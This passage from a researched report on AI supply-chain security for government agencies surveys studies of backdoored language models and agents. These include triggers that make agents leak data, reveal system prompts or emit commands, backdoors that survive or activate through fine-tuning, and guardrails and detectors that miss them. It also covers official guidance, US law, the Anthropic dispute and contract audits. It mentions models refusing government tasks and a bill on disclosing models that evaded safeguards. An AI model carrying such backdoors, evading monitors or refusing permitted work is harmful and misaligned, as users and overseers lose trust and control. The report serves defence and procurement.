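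All of this evidence comes from one kind of work, one agent program and one malicious command. A brief command that the model can copy exactly may survive fine-tuning more easily than a complicated one, and nobody has shown whether the subtle mislabelling that the smugglers want would survive.

### Agents that kept nearly all of the backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that a backdoor could outlast later training. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, the team planted a backdoor that made models write insecure code, and it stayed active through reinforcement learning meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. In one configuration, the insecure code became slightly more common, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or the result of a more capable model.

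*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found much less weakening than Zhan and colleagues did. The researchers planted a backdoor that made customer-service and web-browsing agents send private user data to an attacker's server, then fine-tuned the models on entirely clean data. Attack success stayed above 90% on the customer-service tasks and at 100% on the web tasks, while the agents at first got better at their ordinary work.

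The customer-service result may partly reflect how little relevant data the defender had. The test tasks concerned an airline, but even the largest clean dataset had only 70 airline examples out of 5,000, and the rest covered general use of software tools. Fine-tuning had a much better chance of removing the backdoor from the web agents, because their clean data was the attacker's dataset with the poisoned examples removed. Few agencies could expect to have clean data that matched so closely.

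The two studies also count successful attacks differently. Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, which may involve many steps. Zhan and colleagues checked one response per input. An agent with several chances to misbehave will score higher than one with a single chance, even if the backdoors are equally strong. This probably explains some of the gap, but no one has tested both backdoors under the same conditions.

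In a separate test, reinforcement learning also failed to remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a poisoned agent for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger was absent from the training tasks, and an agent can leak data and still finish its task, so rewarding completion does not penalize leaking.

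Boisvert and colleagues also tried several defences, including *Watch the Weights*, a detection method by Zhong and Raghunathan. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find the main directions in which they changed, then flags inputs on which the model's internal activity along those directions looks abnormal. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so a user would learn almost nothing from an alarm. Boisvert and colleagues blame the data used to teach the detector what is normal, which in the customer-service case came mostly from general tool use and made real airline requests look abnormal. Training the detector on data from an agency's own work might help, although the web detector had learned from 10,000 examples collected in the same test environment and still failed.

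Boisvert and colleagues used four guardrail models, which read text and flag harmful content, to screen training data that an attacker had poisoned directly. Each caught less than 8% of the poisoned examples. The guardrail with the highest detection rate on customer-service data also flagged 51.8% of the clean examples, because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers.

One guardrail did better on another kind of poisoning, in which instructions planted on a web page caused a teacher model to write the bad examples. It caught 69% of those examples with no false alarms. However, two guardrails monitoring the resulting web agent made little difference. Attacks succeeded about 92% of the time without them, 85% with one and 93% with the other. A guardrail that checks one action at a time has trouble here because sending customer details to a server is often part of the agent's job,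 so identifying an attack requires information about which server is receiving them and why.

### When ordinary inputs contain the trigger

Clean training should have a better chance against a trigger that turns up in ordinary data. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) studied one such trigger, the length of the input. A model has to track the order of its tokens, which also gives it information about how many there are. Wen and colleagues poisoned a dataset of programming requests so that the model would reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, whenever an input exceeded 64 tokens, even if it contained no suspicious words or symbols.

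They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. Attack success fell from nearly 100% on inputs past the threshold to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so the office running it would see nothing unusual in its accuracy. Some of the news articles were probably long enough to set off the trigger. If so, the backdoor partly survived even though the training data included triggered inputs with correct answers.

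In another experiment, they planted length triggers in a topic-sorting model and mixed in clean examples that met the length condition but had the right label. With 100 such examples, a trigger that needed one exact length fell to 78% attack success, but one that fired on anything beyond a certain length still worked 95% of the time. They added these corrections alongside the poisoned examples rather than afterwards, so the results are only a rough guide to later fine-tuning. For the coastguard office, the results suggest that a few honest reports containing "amended berth note" might not be enough to remove the backdoor.

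A backdoor triggered by conversation length is awkward for a government user because an analyst could set it off just by continuing to work, without anyone planting a trigger once the model is running. Wen and colleagues trained another model to email out the conversation history when a chat grew long. Among conversations of at least 700 tokens, 75% produced an email command that contained the history.

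### Whether larger models hold on to backdoors more tightly

Hu and colleagues' attack worked better in larger models, and they suggest this is because larger models better retain a rare association through later training. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend with their brand preference. The two teams tested overlapping ranges of model size, so size alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

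The difference between the behaviours the two teams planted may matter more. Later training can change a brand preference because it can come up in many ordinary answers, but a command tied to a particular kind of file path hardly ever comes up in clean data, so training has less opportunity to change it. A larger model's better memory could then help the attacker by preserving the command. This is a guess, since neither team planted the other's behaviour.

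Zhan and colleagues' results give no good basis for predicting how much of a backdoor a frontier model would keep after fine-tuning. Their 7B model kept more of the backdoor than either the 3B or the 30B model. But the 30B model belongs to a newer generation and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and planting the backdoor had badly degraded it.

### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

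Fine-tuning can also make an inherited backdoor start working. Right after pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models seldom ran the attacker's command because they had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor began to work. With the file-path trigger, attack success in the largest model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

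Those rates measure how often the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries, which would require a success rate of only about 8% per try. Zhan and colleagues measured 7% to 20% on single tries, so the two teams may have studied backdoors of fairly similar strength, even though their reported rates are very different.

An attacker can also make fine-tuning itself the trigger for a backdoor, so the input needs no special phrase. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes language models that behave normally until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. In tests on several models, the unwanted behaviours were inserting unrequested advertising, answering harmful requests more often and refusing reasonable ones. They appeared across different datasets, training lengths and training methods, so the attacker did not need to know exactly how the user would fine-tune the model.

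This is particularly awkward for the coastguard office. If it tests the model on arrival, finds no problem and then fine-tunes it, the test results apply to a model it no longer uses. If the fine-tuned model starts refusing reasonable requests, the office will probably blame its own training data.

Researchers have studied the same idea for longer in image models. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, attacked image classifiers that users adapt without changing any weights. The user instead learns a "prompt", here a border of pixels around every image, which steers the frozen model towards a new task. The backdoor works only when the image has both a learned border and the attacker's trigger, a small white square. With both present, one model gave 98.66% of images the attacker's label. The trigger alone affected the backdoored model no more than a clean one, so even someone who tested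 the right trigger before adapting the model would have missed the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues then tried a defence that combines clean fine-tuning with a second stage of training on the fine-tuned copy's internal signals. The attack's success rate rose from 98.66% to 99.10%, while the model's accuracy on the user's task fell from 91.04% to 81.72%. However, the attack depends on users following the supplier's instructions for matching the model's original categories to their new ones, and the poisoned model was about four percentage points less accurate than a clean one on its original task. Image classifiers are far simpler than the models on government networks, so the study is stronger evidence that an attacker can anticipate adaptation than that the same method would work on a language model.

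*Poison-then-Hide* (2026), also about image models, notes that plain fine-tuning can weaken or erase a backdoor by overwriting it. It also lists several attacks designed to survive fine-tuning, including one that puts the backdoor in parts of the model that the attacker expects the user to leave frozen. That attack matters to an agency that trains an adapter, because adapter training leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter may suppress a backdoor while attached, but any backdoor in the original weights remains and could work again if someone detaches the adapter or replaces it with one for another task.

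### What a small remaining risk amounts to

After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Zhan and colleagues' 7B agent still issued the upload command on 2 of 100 inputs in the test that placed the trigger as early as possible. If each exposure to the trigger independently has probability p of activating the backdoor, the chance of at least one activation in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the observed rate of 2%, the chance over 50 exposures is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

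| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 50 exposures | 200 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 8% | 57% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A coding agent could reach 50 exposures quickly if the trigger sat in a file it opens every day. These figures are rough, because two successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Across that range, the chance of at least one activation in 50 exposures would be between roughly 11% and 97%.

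The calculation also generously assumes that the attempts are independent. Zhan and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so the same input would normally produce the same response. Perhaps the backdoor always works in 2% of situations and never in the others. Opening the same file for the same task 50 times would then achieve nothing if the first attempt failed, while an attacker who found a combination that worked could use it repeatedly. Placing the trigger in many different files would better match the assumption of independence.

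How much the remaining risk matters depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who wants a file of passwords needs the backdoor to work only once. Smugglers need it to work on the day their cargo arrives. If fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 2%, the smugglers would lose nearly every shipment, even though the backdoor was still there.

### What the official guidance recommends

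Government advice is more favourable to fine-tuning than most of this research. In March 2026, Australia and seven partner countries released *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from agencies including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and the US National Security Agency. Its passage on "model refining" lists pruning (deleting parts of a model), compression and fine-tuning as effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious modifications.

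The guidance is right that these methods can help. In Zhan and colleagues' main experiment, ordinary training on clean data made the backdoor fail on at least 80% of the inputs where it had previously worked. An agency that was going to fine-tune anyway gets this benefit at no extra cost. But the guidance says only that the techniques can "help reduce some poisoning and malware-embedding attacks", and it warns that they often make the model perform worse. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a pruning method called CLP stopped their attack but reduced the classifier's accuracy on the user's task from 77.52% to 52.10%.

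The guidance is weaker on why the methods work. It explains that changing or removing weights can disrupt the structure of embedded malware, which a reader could easily take to cover both hidden programs and learned backdoors. The explanation makes sense for a program hidden in the weights, because the attacker needs to recover its code exactly and small changes to the weights can corrupt it. A learned backdoor has no exact code to corrupt and, like the model's other abilities, can survive considerable change to the weights.

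The passage on model refining also doesn't cover attackers who prepare for fine-tuning, or models that misbehave only afterwards. Timing may explain the omission. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the March revisions, lists changes to several other mitigations but not to model refining, so the advice probably dates from the previous version. *Watch your steps* was public by 2025, but Zhan and colleagues' study came out after the revision.

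Training aimed at removing backdoors is not yet a dependable substitute. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, then trains the model to forget it, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor. Four outcomes occurred at comparable rates: the unknown backdoor was removed, survived in part, survived in full, or its trigger began to set off a different action. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger has no simple way to tell which outcome occurred.

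The same guidance has more useful advice for an agency that fine-tunes. It recommends testing a model at the start and throughout its life, and especially after fine-tuning, for the stated reason that performance may drift. This schedule would also give the coastguard office a chance to catch behaviour that was absent from the model it accepted, provided that it repeats its security tests as well as its accuracy tests for every new adapter.

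## Choosing a supplier and writing the contract

An agency can repeat its security tests after each round of fine-tuning only if it has the right to run them. That right, and the evidence available for any other check, depend on the kind of model the agency buys and the supplier's written commitments.

### What each kind of model lets the buyer examine

| Supply option | What the buyer can examine | What the buyer must take on trust |
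|---|---|---|
| Closed model, hosted by the provider | Answers to test prompts | The weights, the training data, and whether today's model is the one it tested |
| Closed model, installed on site | Answers from a fixed version; the weights too, if the licence permits | The training data |
| Open weights | The weights and the model's internal activity; other people's published findings | The training data |
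| Open weights and open data | All of that, plus the training text | That the developer really used the data it published |
| Government-built model | Whatever the builders recorded | The outside text and software that the builders used |

Installing a closed model on the coastguard office's own network keeps the version from changing but does not automatically let anyone study the weights. A developer may deliver the weights encrypted or license the office only to run them, so the contract has to grant permission to study them.

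The office needs no such permission with open weights, and outside researchers may already have studied the same file. A few developers also publish their training data, which matters most when the suspected attack is poisoned text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, released its Olmo models and the Dolma 3 dataset it trained them on. The office could search such data for text resembling port inspection reports. Several hundred alarming reports all labelled "routine" would look odd even to someone who didn't know the trigger phrase.

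Openness also helps attackers. Because Dolma 3's preparation tools are public, Graf and colleagues could measure how often planted comments would reach the dataset, and attackers could run the same experiment.

A government that trains its own model can keep every record, vet the staff and choose the training text. But a general-purpose model needs so much text that most of it would probably come from the web, and it could include the smugglers' reports. The government's advantage is that it could search the text for them later.

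### The case against commercial models in military systems

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that armed forces may need to keep their AI systems entirely separate from commercial foundation models. They point out that the software and chips in an AI system are familiar and that existing controls already cover many of them. The new element is what the system learns from its training data, which therefore acts as its specification. Commercial developers assemble that data from scraped web pages and data brokers, so a military buyer adopts a specification that it did not write and usually cannot inspect.

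They also argue that adversaries can practise on commercial models. The model underneath a military version is usually available to the public in some form, even if its weights are closed. An adversary who can only see its answers may still be able to test whether a particular text was in the training data, recover some of that data, or train a copy of the model. The smugglers could simply open an ordinary account and check whether "amended berth note" still works before they send a shipment.

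Much of the paper concerns a different harm, that personal data inside commercial models could help any country with access to them carry out surveillance and choose targets. This is a serious objection to the models, but it applies whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

Khlaaf and colleagues say that narrow models built for a specific military purpose do better at their task. The coastguard office could take this approach by training a small classifier only on its own 5,000 labelled reports. The training data would not include the smugglers' web pages, so the smugglers would have to falsify the office's archive instead. The classifier would probably be worse at classifying unusual reports, because it would have learned all its English from 5,000 documents. For open-ended work such as coding or drafting, where general models have improved greatly since 2024, there may be no narrow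 model to buy.

### The case for commercial models and several suppliers

Defence officials mostly argue from capability and speed. They have warned that the military must use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, as Vincent reports. Emil Michael does not want to depend on one developer, and he also argues that different models suit different missions. He told reporters in September that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. These are second-hand impressions from an official defending the switch, and he gave no test results.

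The official who complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil also told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That gap reflects the restrictions on government systems more than any difference between models, but an agency that chooses a weaker model because it can be inspected will face similar complaints.

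Building a comparable model would be expensive. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, would have needed about 2 × 10²² operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 5,000 times as many, and Khlaaf and colleagues noted in 2024 that almost no existing model had passed it. A defence ministry could easily afford to train a model the size of Souly and colleagues' largest, but it would be far weaker than the models its staff can use at home.

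The choice therefore depends on the task. Sorting port reports is easy enough that a small model with published training data might do it well, in which case the agency has little reason to give up the evidence that data provides. An agency that needs a strong coding agent may find that only closed models are good enough. It would then have less to inspect and would need stricter limits on what the agent can do. Using several suppliers adds work because the agency has to negotiate inspection rights with each one.

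### What US law requires

Congress included several AI security requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law enacted on 18 December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and model files that run malicious code when loaded. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

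The Pentagon also had to review its current practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to cover risks from foreign models and from AI software that staff use without authorisation. Both deadlines have passed. Section 1512 does not require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the report, so the lack of a public copy would not prove that it missed either deadline. A supplier may have to ask its contracting officer whether the policy is in force.

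The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires an AI security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. The framework applies to a system's weights and training data as well as its code. The Pentagon must then write the framework's practices into its contracting rules, so that they bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for it. In doing so, it must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

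Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update, which was due on 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, compares the framework with the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme for contractors. That programme began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act, and the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025. An agency signing a contract now should not wait for the new rules to give it audit rights. They might not do so anyway, since a requirement to protect training data does not give the customer permission to read it.

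The law also bans some models by origin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using or buying AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and names DeepSeek and its Chinese backer, the investment firm High Flyer. The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

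A ban by country is easy to apply when the model's maker is known, but harder when an American company has built its product from a Chinese open-weight model and renamed it. The ban also rules out some of the models that are easiest to inspect, since DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models have open weights. Nor does it address the smugglers' reports, which an American developer could collect as easily as a Chinese one.

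Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements. The Congressional Research Service gives no dates for the team's work or for the ban. Section 6601 of the same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage, and section 6603 covers publicly available models in classified environments.

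The Banks–Gillibrand bill, formally the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would add regular reporting. If it passes, the defense secretary will have 180 days to issue rules for the large contractors it covers. Those companies would have to:

- certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given is still accurate and complete;
- report national security incidents, such as theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
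- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue is material.

They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions that nobody had asked for.

The bill's $100 million threshold would leave out a small firm that fine-tunes a model for one office, even though that firm may have more control over the final weights than the original developer. The bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it on 8 October 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

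### The Anthropic dispute

The best-known legal fight over "supply-chain risk" in AI began with a contract term. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

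A second disagreement made this worse. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, Michael wrote that the inquiry raised concern that the company might cut off its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's term. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, which led to two court cases.

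| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
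| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that section 3252 applies to covert acts and hacks, not to an open refusal to accept a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a hearing before acting.

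Lin found procedural faults too. The Pentagon had not explained which milder measures it considered. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and some claims against individual agencies. She also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

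In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains restrictions into the model, and the court found that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. It rejected the First Amendment claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough.

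Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress meant the 2018 law to address deliberate subversion carried out by deception, and that the majority's reading would let the government apply it to a contractor that openly enforces its contract.

The rulings concern different statutes, so they do not directly contradict each other. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings do differ on whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech.

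Outside commentators have largely kept to the sides they took in court. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* that the appeals ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to force contractors to accept terms.

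On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three earlier cases in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. The exclusion under the 2018 law remained in place while the request was pending.

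### Whether a supplier can alter an installed model

The California court papers contain the most detailed public account of a developer's access to a model on a military network. Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In a declaration from its head of public sector, Anthropic again denied that it could reach an installed model, and the government offered no evidence against this. According to the declaration, the government version also has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

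The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By summary judgment, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the threat was a future version of Claude that Anthropic had poisoned.

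That threat is technically possible. Each Claude update is a newly trained model that replaces the old one, not a small patch as in ordinary software, so every update brings back all the uncertainty of the first delivery. The D.C. Circuit also focused on new versions. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the court answered Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch by saying that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

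Lin asked why testing before deployment would not catch a bad version, and noted that the Pentagon's record contained no answer. Research on backdoors suggests that such testing can miss them. The declaration describes tests that give the model realistic prompts and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human responses. The coastguard office's trial on past reports was a test of this kind, and it missed the backdoor. So the government could have made a better technical argument than the one in its record. But that argument applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

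Restrictions that developers deliberately train into a model are a separate matter, because they keep working after installation even if the developer has no access to the model. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. A refusal like this can disrupt an agency's work, but the developer has not hidden it, and testers can find it with ordinary requests.

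Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a model, and the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. Nobody in either case searched Claude's weights for a backdoor, so an agency should not read the designation as a technical finding about the weights or Lin's ruling as evidence that they are clean.

### Contract terms and the audits they allow

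Until the section 1513 rules arrive, an agency has to negotiate its own access to evidence.

| Contract term | Audit it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Access to training records, including data suppliers, filters and any models that generated data | Searching for suspicious text and tracing it to its source |
| Keeping the training data and intermediate versions of the model for the life of the contract | Investigating a trigger that someone discovers years later |
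| Permission to examine the weights and the model's internal activity | Looking for a backdoor inside the model as well as in its answers |
| A hash of every delivered file, sent separately from the file | Checking that the file is the one the developer released |
| Logs of who could change the data, training code and weights | Investigating a possible insider |
| A written list of the restrictions trained into the model | Telling an intended refusal from a suspicious one |
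| Notice of every change, with the right to refuse or delay it | Testing the new version against the old one before using it |
| Incident reports within a fixed time | Finding and rechecking work that a compromised version did |
| The same duties for subcontractors | Following a problem back through a cloud host or data supplier |

Developers will probably resist showing buyers their training data, which may contain trade secrets, personal information or text whose owners are suing them. As a compromise, the developer could search the data on the buyer's behalf. The coastguard office could ask for every document that resembles a port inspection report and read only those. This should work reasonably well against outsiders such as the smugglers, because the developer also wants to find them. It works less well against a dishonest employee, who might be the person running the search. To guard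 against that, the contract would need to let an independent inspector work on the developer's premises.

The contract should require notice of changes to the model's chat template, standing instructions and filters, as well as its weights. The attackers in the Hugging Face incidents altered chat templates without changing the weights. Notice is much more useful if both versions are available for a period, so that the customer can compare them. If the coastguard office's old and new models each sort 96% of its 1,000 past reports correctly, each gets 40 wrong, so they can disagree on at most 80, which an officer could read in a day or two. This comparison would miss a backdoor that both versions share, or one whose trigger appears in none of the reports.

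An agency could put the Banks–Gillibrand bill's time limits into a contract whether or not Congress passes the bill. The contract should cover suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, because a developer may take months to establish that someone altered its training data. A small office may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms from a large developer. It could buy through a larger department's contract, or choose an open-weight model and do without the developer's cooperation.

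The agency should also have a replacement model already tested and under contract, because it may need to stop using the current one the same day it discovers a backdoor. Switching can take months. More than six months after the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed, about a tenth of its classified systems had still not moved to other models.

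## Checking the training data

An agency that has negotiated access to training records can look for the smugglers' reports before it queries the model. The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the March 2026 guidance from eight countries, has a shorter chapter on data. It states that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't name any datasets or victims.

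The table sets out an audit in the order in which an agency would carry it out.

| Step | What the buyer can do | What only the provider of a closed model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Get the list of sources | Ask for it and compare it with what the provider has published | Compile it, including contractors and any models that generated data |
| Check dates and custody | Read the records and ask about gaps | Keep the records from the day of collection |
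| Verify hashes | Recompute them for any files it receives | Recompute them for data it will not release |
| Filter and sample the content | Choose the search terms and read the results | Run the search over the whole dataset |
| Trace suspicious behaviour | Supply examples of the behaviour | Search the data for text that could have caused it |

### The list of sources

NSA and its partners want developers of foundation models to give buyers assurances about their data and its sources. They also suggest requiring a formal certificate that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. A developer that had never searched its data could sign that certificate honestly, so a buyer should also ask how the developer checked the data.

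The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is the nearest thing to a public source list. The official template has sections on public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and machine-generated data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

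The EU began enforcing the rule on 2 August. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported progress in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that seemed to need one.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. Apertus, a Swiss model with open training data, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. In the same order, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 a C and a D+.

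Those grades measure how well a summary serves people such as copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer used their work. A security auditor needs more detail. The template asks for the top 10% of crawled domain names, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers could not tell whether this meant 10% of each type of content or 10% overall. Either way, the summary would probably leave out the smugglers' small website. If they had posted their reports as comments on a large news site, the summary would list the site but not the comments.

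Some disclosures give only the categories of training data sources. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic lists public web pages, labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data it generated itself. A buyer would also want to know which contractors Anthropic used and which models generated its synthetic data.

### Dates, custody and contractors

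Collection dates let an auditor rule out possible sources of a backdoor. If the smugglers set up their website in March and the developer's last crawl ended in January, that site cannot have caused the backdoor. Dates also help against malicious edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots. NSA cites an estimate that such edits could poison up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia. An auditor could compare the snapshot with the same pages a month later and read what volunteers had removed.

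Custody records show who held the data and who changed it. NSA and its partners recommend a signed database that accepts new entries but never overwrites old ones, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the data's history. If the database fails its certificate check when a training run begins, they advise stopping the run and auditing the database. But a record that begins when a contractor's files reach the developer leaves out everything that happened at the contractor.

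In 2026, attackers breached Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to major AI companies. Mercor confirmed that they got in through LiteLLM, an open-source software library, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have source code and database records, but Mercor did not confirm that the claim was connected to the breach. teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported that the scope was still under investigation.

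The reported harm was exposure of data, not tampering, but an intruder who can copy a database can sometimes edit it too. An intruder who has seen how a developer chooses training examples also knows what kind of fake example would be accepted. An agency whose supplier used Mercor should ask which files arrived between the intrusion and the clean-up, and whether anyone has compared them with earlier copies.

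Developers do not always know how their contractors work. In 2025, a list leaked showing which websites the contractor Surge AI had marked as trusted or banned for work on Claude. Anthropic said it had not known about the list, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Surge AI had apparently drawn it up on its own, so an auditor who read only Anthropic's records would not have found it.

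### What matching hashes establish

If a supplier provides a hash for every file in a dataset, the coastguard office can recompute the hashes to check whether anything has changed since the supplier recorded them. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend this check but caution that a matching hash verifies the data only against its source. It does not detect changes made before publication, so the smugglers' reports would pass.

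NSA's guidance describes a further problem with web crawls. A fixed dataset has a curator who can vouch for the original version, but nobody does this for a crawled web page, so there is no trustworthy hash to compare the page with. Legitimate pages also change all the time.

NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement between sources instead. A developer might use an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them. This works poorly for port inspection reports, because a genuine report may appear in only one place. The rule would discard genuine reports along with false ones, or keep the false ones if the smugglers had copied them to several places.

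The agencies also advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists. Buyers of finished models who followed the same rule would have to give up nearly every general-purpose model on the market. According to the March 2026 guidance, lineage tracking, which would record every change to a dataset since its creation, should help somewhat, but such methods are still in development.

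### Reading a sample

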